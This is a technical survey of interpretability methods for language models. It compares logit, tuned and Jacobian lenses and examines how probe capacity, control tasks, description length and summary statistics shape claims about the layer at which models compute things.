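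When a lens cannot tell certain inputs apart, it minimises average KL divergence by predicting the average of the model's final distributions on those inputs. Here that average gives the answer suggested by the document type a probability of 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 80 per cent. On nine texts out of ten, the tuned lens at layer 3 therefore shows the model's eventual answer with about 80 per cent probability, three layers before the model fetches the fact. The document type does not affect the Jacobian lens's scores, because changing it would not change the final state.

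Gurnee and colleagues observed this kind of error. On prompts with an intermediate step that the model never writes out, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output and miss the step. They found it less useful than either of the other lenses for inspecting internal computation.

In a test on Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found that the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens also tended to matter to the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a direction can matter to the model because a later layer uses it as input. If a state contains "Spain" and a later layer uses it to look up "Madrid", the direction for Spain matters to both the lens and the model, yet the tuned lens may show "Madrid" before that layer has looked it up.

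### Do common words or rare words come first?

When a state contains almost nothing about the next token, a tuned lens outputs the model's average prediction. In English Wikipedia, "the" accounts for 4 to 5 per cent of tokens. If the model on average gives "the" about that much probability, and gives no other token more, a lens with no information will rank "the" first on every text. Its top guess will therefore always be one of the ten most common tokens, even though those ten together get only about a quarter of the probability.

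Gupta and colleagues found that common words led the early tuned-lens guesses in Pythia 6.9B, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. With the logit lens, however, most top guesses in the early layers came from outside the thousand most common tokens. They attribute this to the tens of thousands of tokens in that group, since nearly random scores will usually put one of them first. The same layers could therefore appear to favor common words or rare ones, depending on the lens.

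Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens creates the preference for common words. They first compared the average probability each lens gives every token with the average at the model's final layer. The tuned lens matched the final layer closely, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. So the tuned lens does not inflate common words on average. But its training pushes it towards this match at every layer, so a lens that had learned only the average would also pass this test.

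They also retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B after cutting the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000, to the level of a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. This is better evidence because it shows that the result doesn't depend on how heavily training weights that one word. However, the other common tokens kept their full weight and the unembedding stays frozen, so a map that moves uninformative states towards "a" and "this" may well raise "the" too.

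Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias in the lens should show up at every layer, because they trained all layers with the same loss. That would be true of a constant bias, but a fallback appears only where the state contains little information about the output, mostly in the early layers. Training a tuned lens on shuffled states, which contain no information about the text, would show how much of the pattern comes from the fallback alone.

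The same doubt applies to their finding that easy words need fewer layers. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", the tuned lens first ranked it top at around layer 5 on average. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, this took until about layer 20. But a lens that guesses "the" by default will be right early whenever the model's final prediction is "the", so it would show this gap even if the model settled on every word at the same depth.

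This problem affects their results on names and places less, because such tokens are rarely the default. For facts with three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, the first token reached the top at around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A learned map may still have made the later tokens reach the top earlier, since it could learn that "City" often follows "York" and predict it from the current token alone.

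The strongest support for the tuned lens in this work comes from an experiment that doesn't use a lens. Gupta and colleagues gave models four-option exam questions and sentiment questions with the answers "positive" and "negative". They copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on an exam question. When they copied it in early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative".

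They compared the depth of this switch with the first layer at which the tuned lens's top-ranked answers were all valid options. The two depths matched well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but in Llama 3 8B the tuned lens showed the change too late. Its top answers in that model included "neutral", which was not an option, and sometimes an option in lower case, so the strict definition delayed the measured transition. For these tasks, the tuned lens located a real change in three of the four models.

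### Choosing a layer for steering

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change a model's output. Because its effect depends on the layer, it can be used to compare how useful lenses are in practice. Billa (2026) compared lenses this way in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, using Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, and five families of short prompts such as "2 + 5 =" and "Paris is the capital of".

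For each family, Billa chose one target answer and computed a steering vector by subtracting the average state of the other prompts from the average state of the prompts with that answer. Billa added this vector to the other prompts' states, one layer at a time, and measured how much the target's probability rose. The recommended layer for each lens was the one where its top prediction was most often correct. The table lists these layers and the steering effect at each, as a share of the largest effect at any layer.

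| Family | Best layer | Logit lens's layer | Share of best effect | Tuned lens's layer | Share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The logit lens picked the best layer or came very close in four families, and the tuned lens did so in one. Billa's explanation is that the logit lens measures what steering uses. Write C for the final normalisation followed by the unembedding. If C is roughly linear, adding a vector d to a state h gives

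C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so d raises the target's score if C(d) is high for that token. The logit lens applies the same C, whereas the tuned lens first applies a learned map that the model doesn't contain. Across three models, the score that C(d) gave the target correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84.

The equation leaves out the later layers, which a vector d added at layer 22 must pass through before the model applies C. To first order, the vector's effect on the scores is C(J · d), where J is the Jacobian for that prompt. This is close to C(d) only if J is close to the identity. The best layers in Billa's table are all between 22 and 24, numbered from 0, so C(d) is a reasonable approximation there, but it would be much less reliable in the middle of the model.

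Always steering at layer 24, which Billa also tried, does nearly as well as the logit lens. It gives between 99 and 100 per cent of the best effect in three families, 92 per cent in arithmetic and 79 per cent in geography. The logit lens may succeed largely because its accuracy peaks late, where steering happens to work. Two of the logit lens's wins also rest on very few examples, as the steering vector for analogy came from three target prompts and the one for word transformation from four.

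The logit lens's failure in geography may not mean much either. It identified the final layer as the best, with an accuracy of 28 per cent, although the model answered 60 per cent of the prompts correctly. The logit lens should reproduce the model's output at the last layer, so the gap suggests a measurement problem there. When Billa left out the final layer, the logit lens found the best layer for geography as well.

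None of this means the prediction starts at layer 23 or 24. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the logit lens scored zero until layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. A small nonlinear network that Billa trained on the model's hidden states gave the right token over 90 per cent of the time at layer 5, though a trained network may compute part of the answer itself. Answers first appeared two to five layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. Billa considers the tuned lens better for finding when a concept first emerges and the logit lens better for choosing where to steer.

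### Reading words that the model has not said

The Jacobian lens often shows words that are neither the input nor the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers and changed to "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next token.

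The prediction "edly" may have formed many layers before the Jacobian lens shows it, at the very end. J_l averages effects on all later positions, so a word the model may write at some later point can outrank the word it is about to write. The Jacobian lens is therefore a poor tool for finding where next-token predictions form, and a better one for finding intermediate steps such as "nine".

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens's readouts in roughly the first third of Claude's layers were noisy and mostly meaningless. The model may not yet have formed such concepts there, or the lens may be inaccurate, since a single average matrix is least likely to describe what the remaining layers do when there are many of them. In the last several layers, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agreed closely. In the layers before those, the logit lens still showed much of the same structure,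 but less reliably.

The choice of lens can change the layer at which a prediction seems to form. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a small trained network to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 78 layers and 743 billion parameters. On a photo of a dog on grass, they compared the scores for "dog" and "grass" at each patch of the image. Under the logit lens, "dog" began to win on the dog's patches only in the middle layers, as though recognising the animal took half the model's layers. Under the Jacobian lens, "dog" won from layer 12, and in a control comparing dogs with cats, the distinction was present from the first layer.

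The control also exposed a bias in the logit lens. On pictures of cats, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat's patches until about layer 45. Lee and colleagues conclude that the concept is already present in the image input and that GLM-5.2's layers mainly translate it into the output vocabulary. The Jacobian lens supports the early presence of the concept. But since J_l includes the average effect of all the remaining layers, an early "dog" reading doesn't show that the model has already translated the concept into the output vocabulary.

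Lee and colleagues also tested this reading by steering. Adding the Jacobian-lens direction for "cat" to the patches of a dog image put "cat" ahead of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Adding the unembedding row for "cat", the direction that the logit lens uses, did so at most once. The equation with J explains both this result and Billa's, which looks like the opposite. Billa steered best in the last few layers, where J is close to the identity. Lee and colleagues changed the image tokens, which can affect the answer only through attention in later layers, so the unembedding alone could not predict the effect.

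The logit lens sometimes gives a stronger signal than the Jacobian lens. When Lee and colleagues repeated the dog-and-cat test on smaller Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens gave weak readings, and the logit lens gave the stronger signal in late layers. Steering with the Jacobian directions changed at most one of 12 answers. The Qwen3 models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training as well as size, so the cause of these weaker results is unclear.

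### A curve that survived a change of lens

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) compared the Jacobian lens and the logit lens at different depths in four models, using questions with a hidden middle step. For example, to complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model needs Spain, which the text never mentions. At the token where the answer begins, they checked whether each lens ranked the hidden word among its top 100 tokens, then subtracted the same score for an unrelated word. In their main experiment, scripted agents first tried to talk the model into a wrong answer.

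In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B, the Jacobian lens found the hidden word many layers before the logit lens did. Llama-3.1-8B was in between. When the scripted agents agreed with the right answer, the Jacobian lens scored 0.52 over layers 17 to 23 of Llama's 32, against 0.07 for the logit lens.

In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens gave similar curves, and both picked up the hidden word together, only near the output. Ni and Zou compared the lenses over layers 32 and 34 to 40, which they chose without looking at the logit lens. When the model answered alone, the Jacobian lens scored 0.82 and the logit lens 0.78. The lenses agreed less when the model gave in to the wrong answer, with the Jacobian lens scoring 0.24 and the logit lens 0.05.

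The size of the gap depends on the cutoff of 100 tokens, which Ni and Zou adopted after a cutoff of 10 left them with no usable layers in their development data. When they compared the ranks directly in models that had given in, the Jacobian lens lost its advantage in Qwen3.6-27B, and the logit lens did slightly better in Gemma. So the logit lens also showed some trace of the hidden word in the same layers, but the word ranked too low to count. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had also chosen layers where the Jacobian lens had an advantage, although they used separate data to choose them.

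### Claims about depth that each lens can support

If the logit lens shows the model's final answer at some layer and at every later one, the answer is in output format by that layer. This is evidence of when the answer is ready, provided the lens doesn't favour that word on every text. If the answer appears only in late layers, that doesn't show that the model computed it late, because it may have been present earlier in another format.

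The tuned lens provides evidence that a linear map can predict the output from a layer's state. In GPT-2 small, it may do better than the logit lens because the state already contains the answer in a format that later layers will change, or because the state contains clues that the tuned lens maps to a likely answer. Comparing the two lenses' curves cannot distinguish these cases. An intervention such as Gupta and colleagues' patching experiment can help, because it tests what the remaining layers do with the state.

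The Jacobian lens can support the claim that a state contains something that, on average, makes the model more likely to output a particular word now or later. It can show that "nine" comes before "seven", or that information about a dog is present in GLM-5.2's early layers, but not when the model settles on the next token. Gemma-4-E4B's late rise is safer to report than the Qwen models' early one because it appears under both lenses. Both lenses depend on the same unembedding matrix, though, so information that neither can translate into words could be present much earlier.

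## Can a probe's own capacity shape the curve across layers?

A probe's capacity can shape the curve because the probe learns its task from labelled examples. Its accuracy at a layer therefore depends both on what the layer contains and on what the probe can work out or memorise. If that balance shifts with depth, accuracy changes across layers even where the model does nothing new. Probes are still useful because they can find properties that aren't words in the vocabulary, such as part of speech, which no lens can show.

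### How researchers draw a probing curve

A researcher freezes the model, runs it on labelled data and trains a separate probe on the states at each layer. The curve plots each probe's accuracy on fresh examples against depth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. Each probe was a linear classifier that computed softmax(W · h + b) from a layer's features h, and training changed only W and b.

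Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier in which each block adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do. They wanted to know whether successive blocks refine the representation a little at a time or change it fundamentally. Probe error fell almost steadily, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block. The largest drop, from 51 to 41 per cent, came at one of three points where the network shrinks the image and doubles the number of channels. Because they pooled each channel into one number, the probe's input also doubled there, from 1,024 to 2,048 numbers, and the larger probe may explain part of the drop. It can't explain all of it, since the error barely moved at the other two points. Transformer layers all have the same width, so this particular problem doesn't arise.

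The same work found a more serious problem with inferring stages from such curves. Before training, probe error in a small network for recognising handwritten digits already fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers. Random layers can make a property easier to classify, so a curve that improves with depth doesn't show that training gave those layers a particular function.

### Flexible probes and linear probes

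Suppose that half the nouns are plural, and that one entry x of the state is 0 for singular nouns and either +1 or −1, equally often, for plural ones. At layer 5, the model writes x² into a new entry.

Through layer 4, a linear probe can only set a threshold on x. Its best choice is to call a noun plural if x is above 0.5, which gets every singular noun and half of the plural ones right, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. From layer 5 it reads x² and scores 100 per cent. Its curve suggests that plural information first appears at layer 5, but the information was there from the start and only its format changed. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the square itself, so it scores 100 per cent at every layer, and its flat curve doesn't show that the model computed x² at layer 5.

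Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found signs that real probes do this kind of computation. They trained a linear probe and an MLP probe, a small network with a hidden layer, to label parts of speech. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often labelled the word ending in "-s" as a plural proper noun, where the correct label was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesize that the MLP probe separately picked up signs that the word was plural and signs that it was a proper noun, then combined them into a label.

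In larger models, the type of probe can change the shape of the whole curve. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and trained probes to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). Linear probes predicted lemmas with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, then got steadily worse. The steepest fall among the English models was in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from 0.9 to 0.3. The accuracy of MLP probes fell less. Li and Subramani conclude that the later layers store a word's identity in an increasingly nonlinear form, but a researcher who saw only the linear curve might conclude that the models discard it.

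For inflection, the linear and MLP probes both scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored only 0.65 to 0.90 on the same task, and their scores fell in later layers. Because all three probes used the same hidden states, this decline probably reflects the random forests more than the models.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word type in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help with this task. The probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag, and it can do no better than chance on words that didn't appear in training. The probe's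 selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word. On the first layer, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have memorised nearly all the tags. With only 10 hidden units, it still got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

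Claims about stages depend on comparing layers. The table also includes a baseline that passes ELMo's own word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network. The control column is accuracy minus selectivity.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Control | Selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
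| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, as several earlier studies had found. With the linear probe, however, selectivity is 5.4 points higher at layer 2, so the curve rises with depth instead of falling. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it as a shortcut, since many words nearly always have the same tag.

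The reversal did not occur with a bilinear probe (the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words) on the harder task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. Layer 1 had both higher accuracy (89.7 per cent, against 84.5 on layer 2) and higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective with all probes on both tasks, but their results include this exception.

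An invented example with five layers shows what the correction can do to the shape of a longer curve.

| Layer | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 88 | 62 | 26 |
| 3 | 92 | 70 | 22 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 | 12 |
| 5 | 90 | 85 | 5 |

The accuracy curve rises to a plateau, as if the model worked out the property by layer 3 and then kept it. The selectivity curve, which comes from the same five states, peaks at layer 2 and then falls, as if the model had a brief stage devoted to the property. The probe's own capacity may also have shaped the curve from Lad and colleagues' word-sense probe, whose peak marks their feature-engineering stage.

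The selectivity curve may not be the true one, because the real task and the control task use separately trained probes. A control accuracy of 85 per cent shows that the layer-5 probe could have memorised many words, not that the real-task probe did. The 90 per cent on the real task might rest entirely on grammatical information. In the example, word identity also becomes easier to read with depth. In ELMo and most of the models that Li and Subramani tested, it becomes harder for a linear probe to read, so the correction would usually favour late layers.

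### Control accuracy also depends on the model

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. They ran the part-of-speech control on GPT-2 small and on a copy with all its parameters reset to random values. If the control measured the probe alone, accuracy on the control task should have been the same for both models.

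| Method | Trained GPT-2: real | Control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Control accuracy fell sharply on the random model with every method. That makes sense, because a probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if it can recognise "dog" in the state. But the untrained ELMo baseline had higher control accuracy than the trained layers, probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and left only the layers above them untrained.

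The last row shows how much the two checks can differ. Prompting uses no separate classifier. Instead, a short sequence of learned vectors steers the model to answer the question itself. By selectivity, prompting looks like the worst of the three methods. On the random model, though, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6 per cent), so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues trust the random-model check. Their result means that a selectivity curve across layers mixes changes in the property with changes in how easily a probe can recognise words. Plotting accuracy and control accuracy separately separates the two.

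Selectivity also depends on how the probe is trained. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) reports 96 per cent accuracy on real tags and 63 per cent on random ones for an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its selectivity is therefore 33, compared with 4.5 for the large MLP probe on ELMo. One difference is that Starace and colleagues stopped the control training after as many updates as the real task had taken, and memorising thousands of arbitrary pairs usually takes longer than learning a rule. We therefore can't rank the two models by comparing a selectivity of 33 in one study with 26 in another.

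### Measuring the effort to learn the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for the effort behind a probe's accuracy score. The description length is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the model's states, using a code based on the probe's predictions. *EigenNoise* (2022) treats a shorter code as a sign of a more regular relation between states and labels.

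*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) sets out two standard ways to compute description length. In online coding, the probe predicts each label from the examples it has already seen, then trains on that label. Each prediction adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the probe gave the right label. In variational coding, the total is the number of bits needed to encode the labels plus a penalty for the probe's complexity, measured by how far training moves the distribution over its weights from a fixed starting distribution. Under either method, memorising labels increases the description length.

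Suppose a probe is trained to assign one of 45 possible tags to each of 10,000 words. Encoding a tag takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, before training and 0.2 bits once the probe has learned the task, with an abrupt switch between the two rates. The probe needs 500 examples to learn the task at layer A and 4,000 at layer B, so the totals are about 4,600 bits for layer A and 23,200 for layer B. The final accuracy is the same at both layers, so an accuracy curve would show a plateau from A to B, although the description length is five times as long at B.

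Voita and Titov report that description length is more informative and more stable than standard probes. It still depends on the type of probe. In the plural example above, a linear probe's many wrong guesses would lengthen its code through layer 4, whereas an MLP probe would soon have a short code at every layer. Description length helps separate memorising from regularity, but by choosing the probe, the researcher still decides which regularities count as easy.

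### Can a layer add information?

A more basic objection came from Pimentel and colleagues in 2020. As Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, summarise it, BERT can't introduce new linguistic information by processing a sentence, which casts doubt on probing as a science. The argument rests on the data processing inequality. Write H_l for the states of all tokens at layer l, and Y for the property. Since the model computes H_(l+1) from H_l alone,

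I(H_(l+1); Y) ≤ I(H_l; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. A perfect probe that read all the states could only get flat or falling curves. On this view, as Li and colleagues describe it, researchers should always use the best probe they can find, since it reveals the most of what is there.

Alain and Bengio had already accepted the data processing inequality, but they argued that a network turns information into a more convenient form. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion next to the raw bytes of the same file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would warn someone in time to run. A linear probe measures one kind of convenience, how easily a linear classifier can use the information. A rising curve can therefore be evidence that the model is making information easier to use in this way, but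 not that later layers contain more of it.

The inequality also applies less widely than it first seems, because most probes read the state of one token, and attention can bring that token information from elsewhere in the sentence. At layer 0, the vector for "it" contains no information about what "it" refers to. Twenty layers later it may, and then even a perfect probe on that single vector would show a rise. A curve for one token can therefore rise because information moved there or because the format of information already there changed. If the curves for a linear probe and a flexible probe with plenty of training data rise at the same layer, information has probably moved. If only the linear probe's curve rises, a change of format is more likely.

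### The dispute over BERT's pipeline

The longest argument about probing curves concerns BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once and learns mainly by filling in hidden words. Older language software often worked as a pipeline, labelling parts of speech first, then grammar, then meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

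They used eight tasks and two measures of depth. For one measure, the probe reads a weighted mixture of all layers,

h = γ · Σ s_l · h_l

where the weights s_l sum to one and training sets them together with the probe. The centre of gravity, Σ l · s_l, is the average layer under these weights. For the other measure, they trained a series of probes, where the probe for layer l reads a mixture of layers 0 to l. The gain Δ_l is how much the score improves when layer l joins the mixture, and the expected layer is

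Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

summed from layer 1 upwards, so that it leaves out whatever the probe gets right from the word embeddings alone.

The two measures give very different depths for the same processing. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the gains in score were mostly largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that simple shortcuts are enough to classify many examples in the early layers, and that the weights tend to be highest on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. They also warn that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

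Even in the original paper, the order held only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the team, after identifying it as the thing that got smoked, so a decision about meaning came before the final decision about a simpler label.

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) attributes part of the difference in expected layer between tasks to context length. Suppose task A resolves at layer 3 on short contexts and layer 8 on long ones, and task B at layers 2 and 7. B resolves earlier at either length. But if 90 per cent of A's examples are short and 90 per cent of B's are long, the averages are 3.5 for A and 6.5 for B, so B seems to resolve later.

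Niu and colleagues then tested the pipeline claim statistically. Across the eight tasks, expected layer correlated strongly with pipeline order (r = 0.933), but centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). A measure of how unevenly the gains are spread over the layers correlated with pipeline order almost as strongly as expected layer did (r = −0.869). So the tasks that seem to come late may just have gains that are spread more evenly across the layers.

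Small gains at many later layers can raise a task's expected layer well above the layer where it gains most. If a task gains 10 points at layer 1 and nothing afterwards, its expected layer is 1. If another gains 10 points at layer 1 and half a point at each of layers 2 to 24, its expected layer is 7.4, although its largest gain is also at layer 1. Niu and colleagues report that in BERT-large the gains of all eight tasks peaked in the first four layers, and those of six tasks peaked in the very first. They add that layer numbers only give an order, so averaging them is a statistical mistake. In their view, the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic part spread more evenly.

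They also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had placed surface properties at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Across the study's ten tasks, the rank correlation between each task's best layer and its place in that order was 0.596. It dropped to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Some differences between layers were tiny. For example, accuracy on verb tense varied by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

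Their own probe, GridLoc, learns separate weights over tokens and layers for each sentence. Trained with 20 random seeds, it gave a similar result, with a rank correlation of 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The results also changed with the seed. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the layer with the highest weight varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. GridLoc has plenty of capacity, since it contains a recurrent network and an MLP classifier, so the doubts about trained probes apply to it too. But a boundary that moves with the random seed is hard to attribute to BERT.

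On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues reproduced the order from parts of speech to coreference with an MLP probe. With a linear probe, three of the other four tasks came out earlier than parts of speech, and with prompting, parts of speech came last. The MLP result used mixing weights over layers, while the other two counted the attention heads left in each layer after pruning 48 of 144. Since each layer has 12 heads, the centre of gravity of the remaining 96 must lie between layers 4.5 and 8.5, a narrow range for separating five tasks. The method of summarizing layers may therefore explain as much of the disagreement as the choice of probe.

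The split between surface properties and everything else has held up best in this dispute. The finer ordering of syntax before semantics depends on the probe and the summary statistic.

### A transition that appears only with many classes

The set of labels can also create or remove a boundary. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) probed two models that find objects in images: DINO-DETR, which works from images alone, and Grounding DINO, which also takes text. At each layer of the decoder, which produces the detections, they trained two linear probes to reproduce the model's own predictions, one for the object's class and one for its position.

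Accuracy started below its final level, dropped through the intermediate layers, then rose sharply after a particular layer. Nandigramwar and colleagues call this a phase transition and divide the decoder into extraction, reorganisation and refinement stages. They describe the transition as a fundamental property of how such networks learn, but in classification it appeared only when there were many classes. They argue this is because a few distinctive classes don't require complex transformations.

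A simple model shows how the number of classes could matter even if the decoder did the same thing in both cases. In this model, a probe gives every class a score with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the right class has an advantage that starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each layer.

| Layer | Advantage of the right class | Accuracy with 2 classes | Accuracy with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
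| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 98% | 41% |
| 4 | 4 | 99.8% | 76% |
| 5 | 5 | >99.9% | 95% |
| 6 | 6 | >99.9% | >99% |

With two classes, accuracy improves immediately and levels off by layer 3. With a thousand, it stays near zero for two layers and then rises sharply between layers 2 and 4, because the correct class has to outscore all 999 others, some of which score high by chance. A researcher would see a transition only in the thousand-class column.

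This model doesn't produce the dip before the surge, so the dip needs another explanation. Nandigramwar and colleagues argue that the information about the labels itself falls and then recovers. In a plain chain of layers, the data processing inequality rules out such a recovery, because lost information can't come back. Decoders of this type receive the image features again at every layer, so a recovery is possible. However, a linear probe would give the same curve if the information only changed format temporarily. Training an MLP probe on the same layers would help to distinguish these explanations.

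## If information can be decoded at a layer, does the model use it there?

A model doesn't necessarily use information at the layer where a probe can decode it, and may use it many layers later or never. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer to tell whether a word begins a phrase. The probe was right 85 per cent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 59 per cent. When they erased this information from the layer, BERT predicted words as well as before.

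### Three depths in one small model

Suppose a model with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, completes "By the river, the bank was" with "muddy" and "After the robbery, the bank was" with "closed". An attention head in layer 2 attends from "bank" to "river" or "robbery" and writes the sense of "bank" into the hidden state at that word. A head in layer 7 copies the sense to the last token, "was". The MLP in layer 10 uses it to raise the score of "muddy" or "closed".

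The table shows the results of applying three tools to the state that enters each layer. The middle column gives the model's own accuracy after an experimenter erases the sense of "bank" from that word's state.

| State entering layer | Probe on "bank" | Model after erasing the sense from "bank" | Logit lens on "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3–7 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 8–10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
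| 11 and final state | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sense becomes decodable at layer 3, the model reads it in layer 7, and it reaches the prediction at layer 11. The probe's accuracy curve shows only the first of these layers. Accuracy stays at 100 per cent after layer 7 because nothing removes the sense from a state that the model no longer reads.

Erasing the sense at layer 3 does damage even though nothing reads it until layer 7, so damage at a layer means only that something from that layer onwards depends on the information. The information is used at the depth where erasing it stops doing damage. A probe or an erasure at the wrong token would miss the information altogether.

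### The argument for a feature-engineering stage

Lad and colleagues find that their word-sense probe is most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still shows high entropy. They infer that semantic features exist in those layers but don't yet contribute to the prediction.

The evidence that the features exist comes only from the probe, but the claim that they don't yet contribute depends on the lens. The logit lens can show a prediction later than the model forms it, and the tuned lens can show it earlier, so switching lenses changes where the stage appears to end without showing where it actually ends.

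The two curves also come from different tokens. The probe reads the target word in sentences from the Word-in-Context task, whereas the entropy is averaged over next-token predictions on text from the Pile. High average entropy doesn't show what the model does with the sense of "bank" in a sentence where that sense matters.

Even a perfect lens could miss when the model first uses a feature, because a feature can help build other features for several layers before any prediction changes. In the twelve-layer example, a head reads the sense in layer 7, but the lens stays at 50 per cent through layer 10. To find where the model uses the sense, an experimenter would have to erase it at each layer and observe the output on sentences that depend on it. Lad and colleagues base their argument on the probe and the lens instead.

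### Properties that a task doesn't need

A model may also store a property it has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They probed the encoders for the tense of the main verb and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

For each property, they built a training set in which it never varied. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past. Tense can't help tell the answers apart in such a set, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. For comparison, they trained the same encoder on an equally large sample in which tense did vary.

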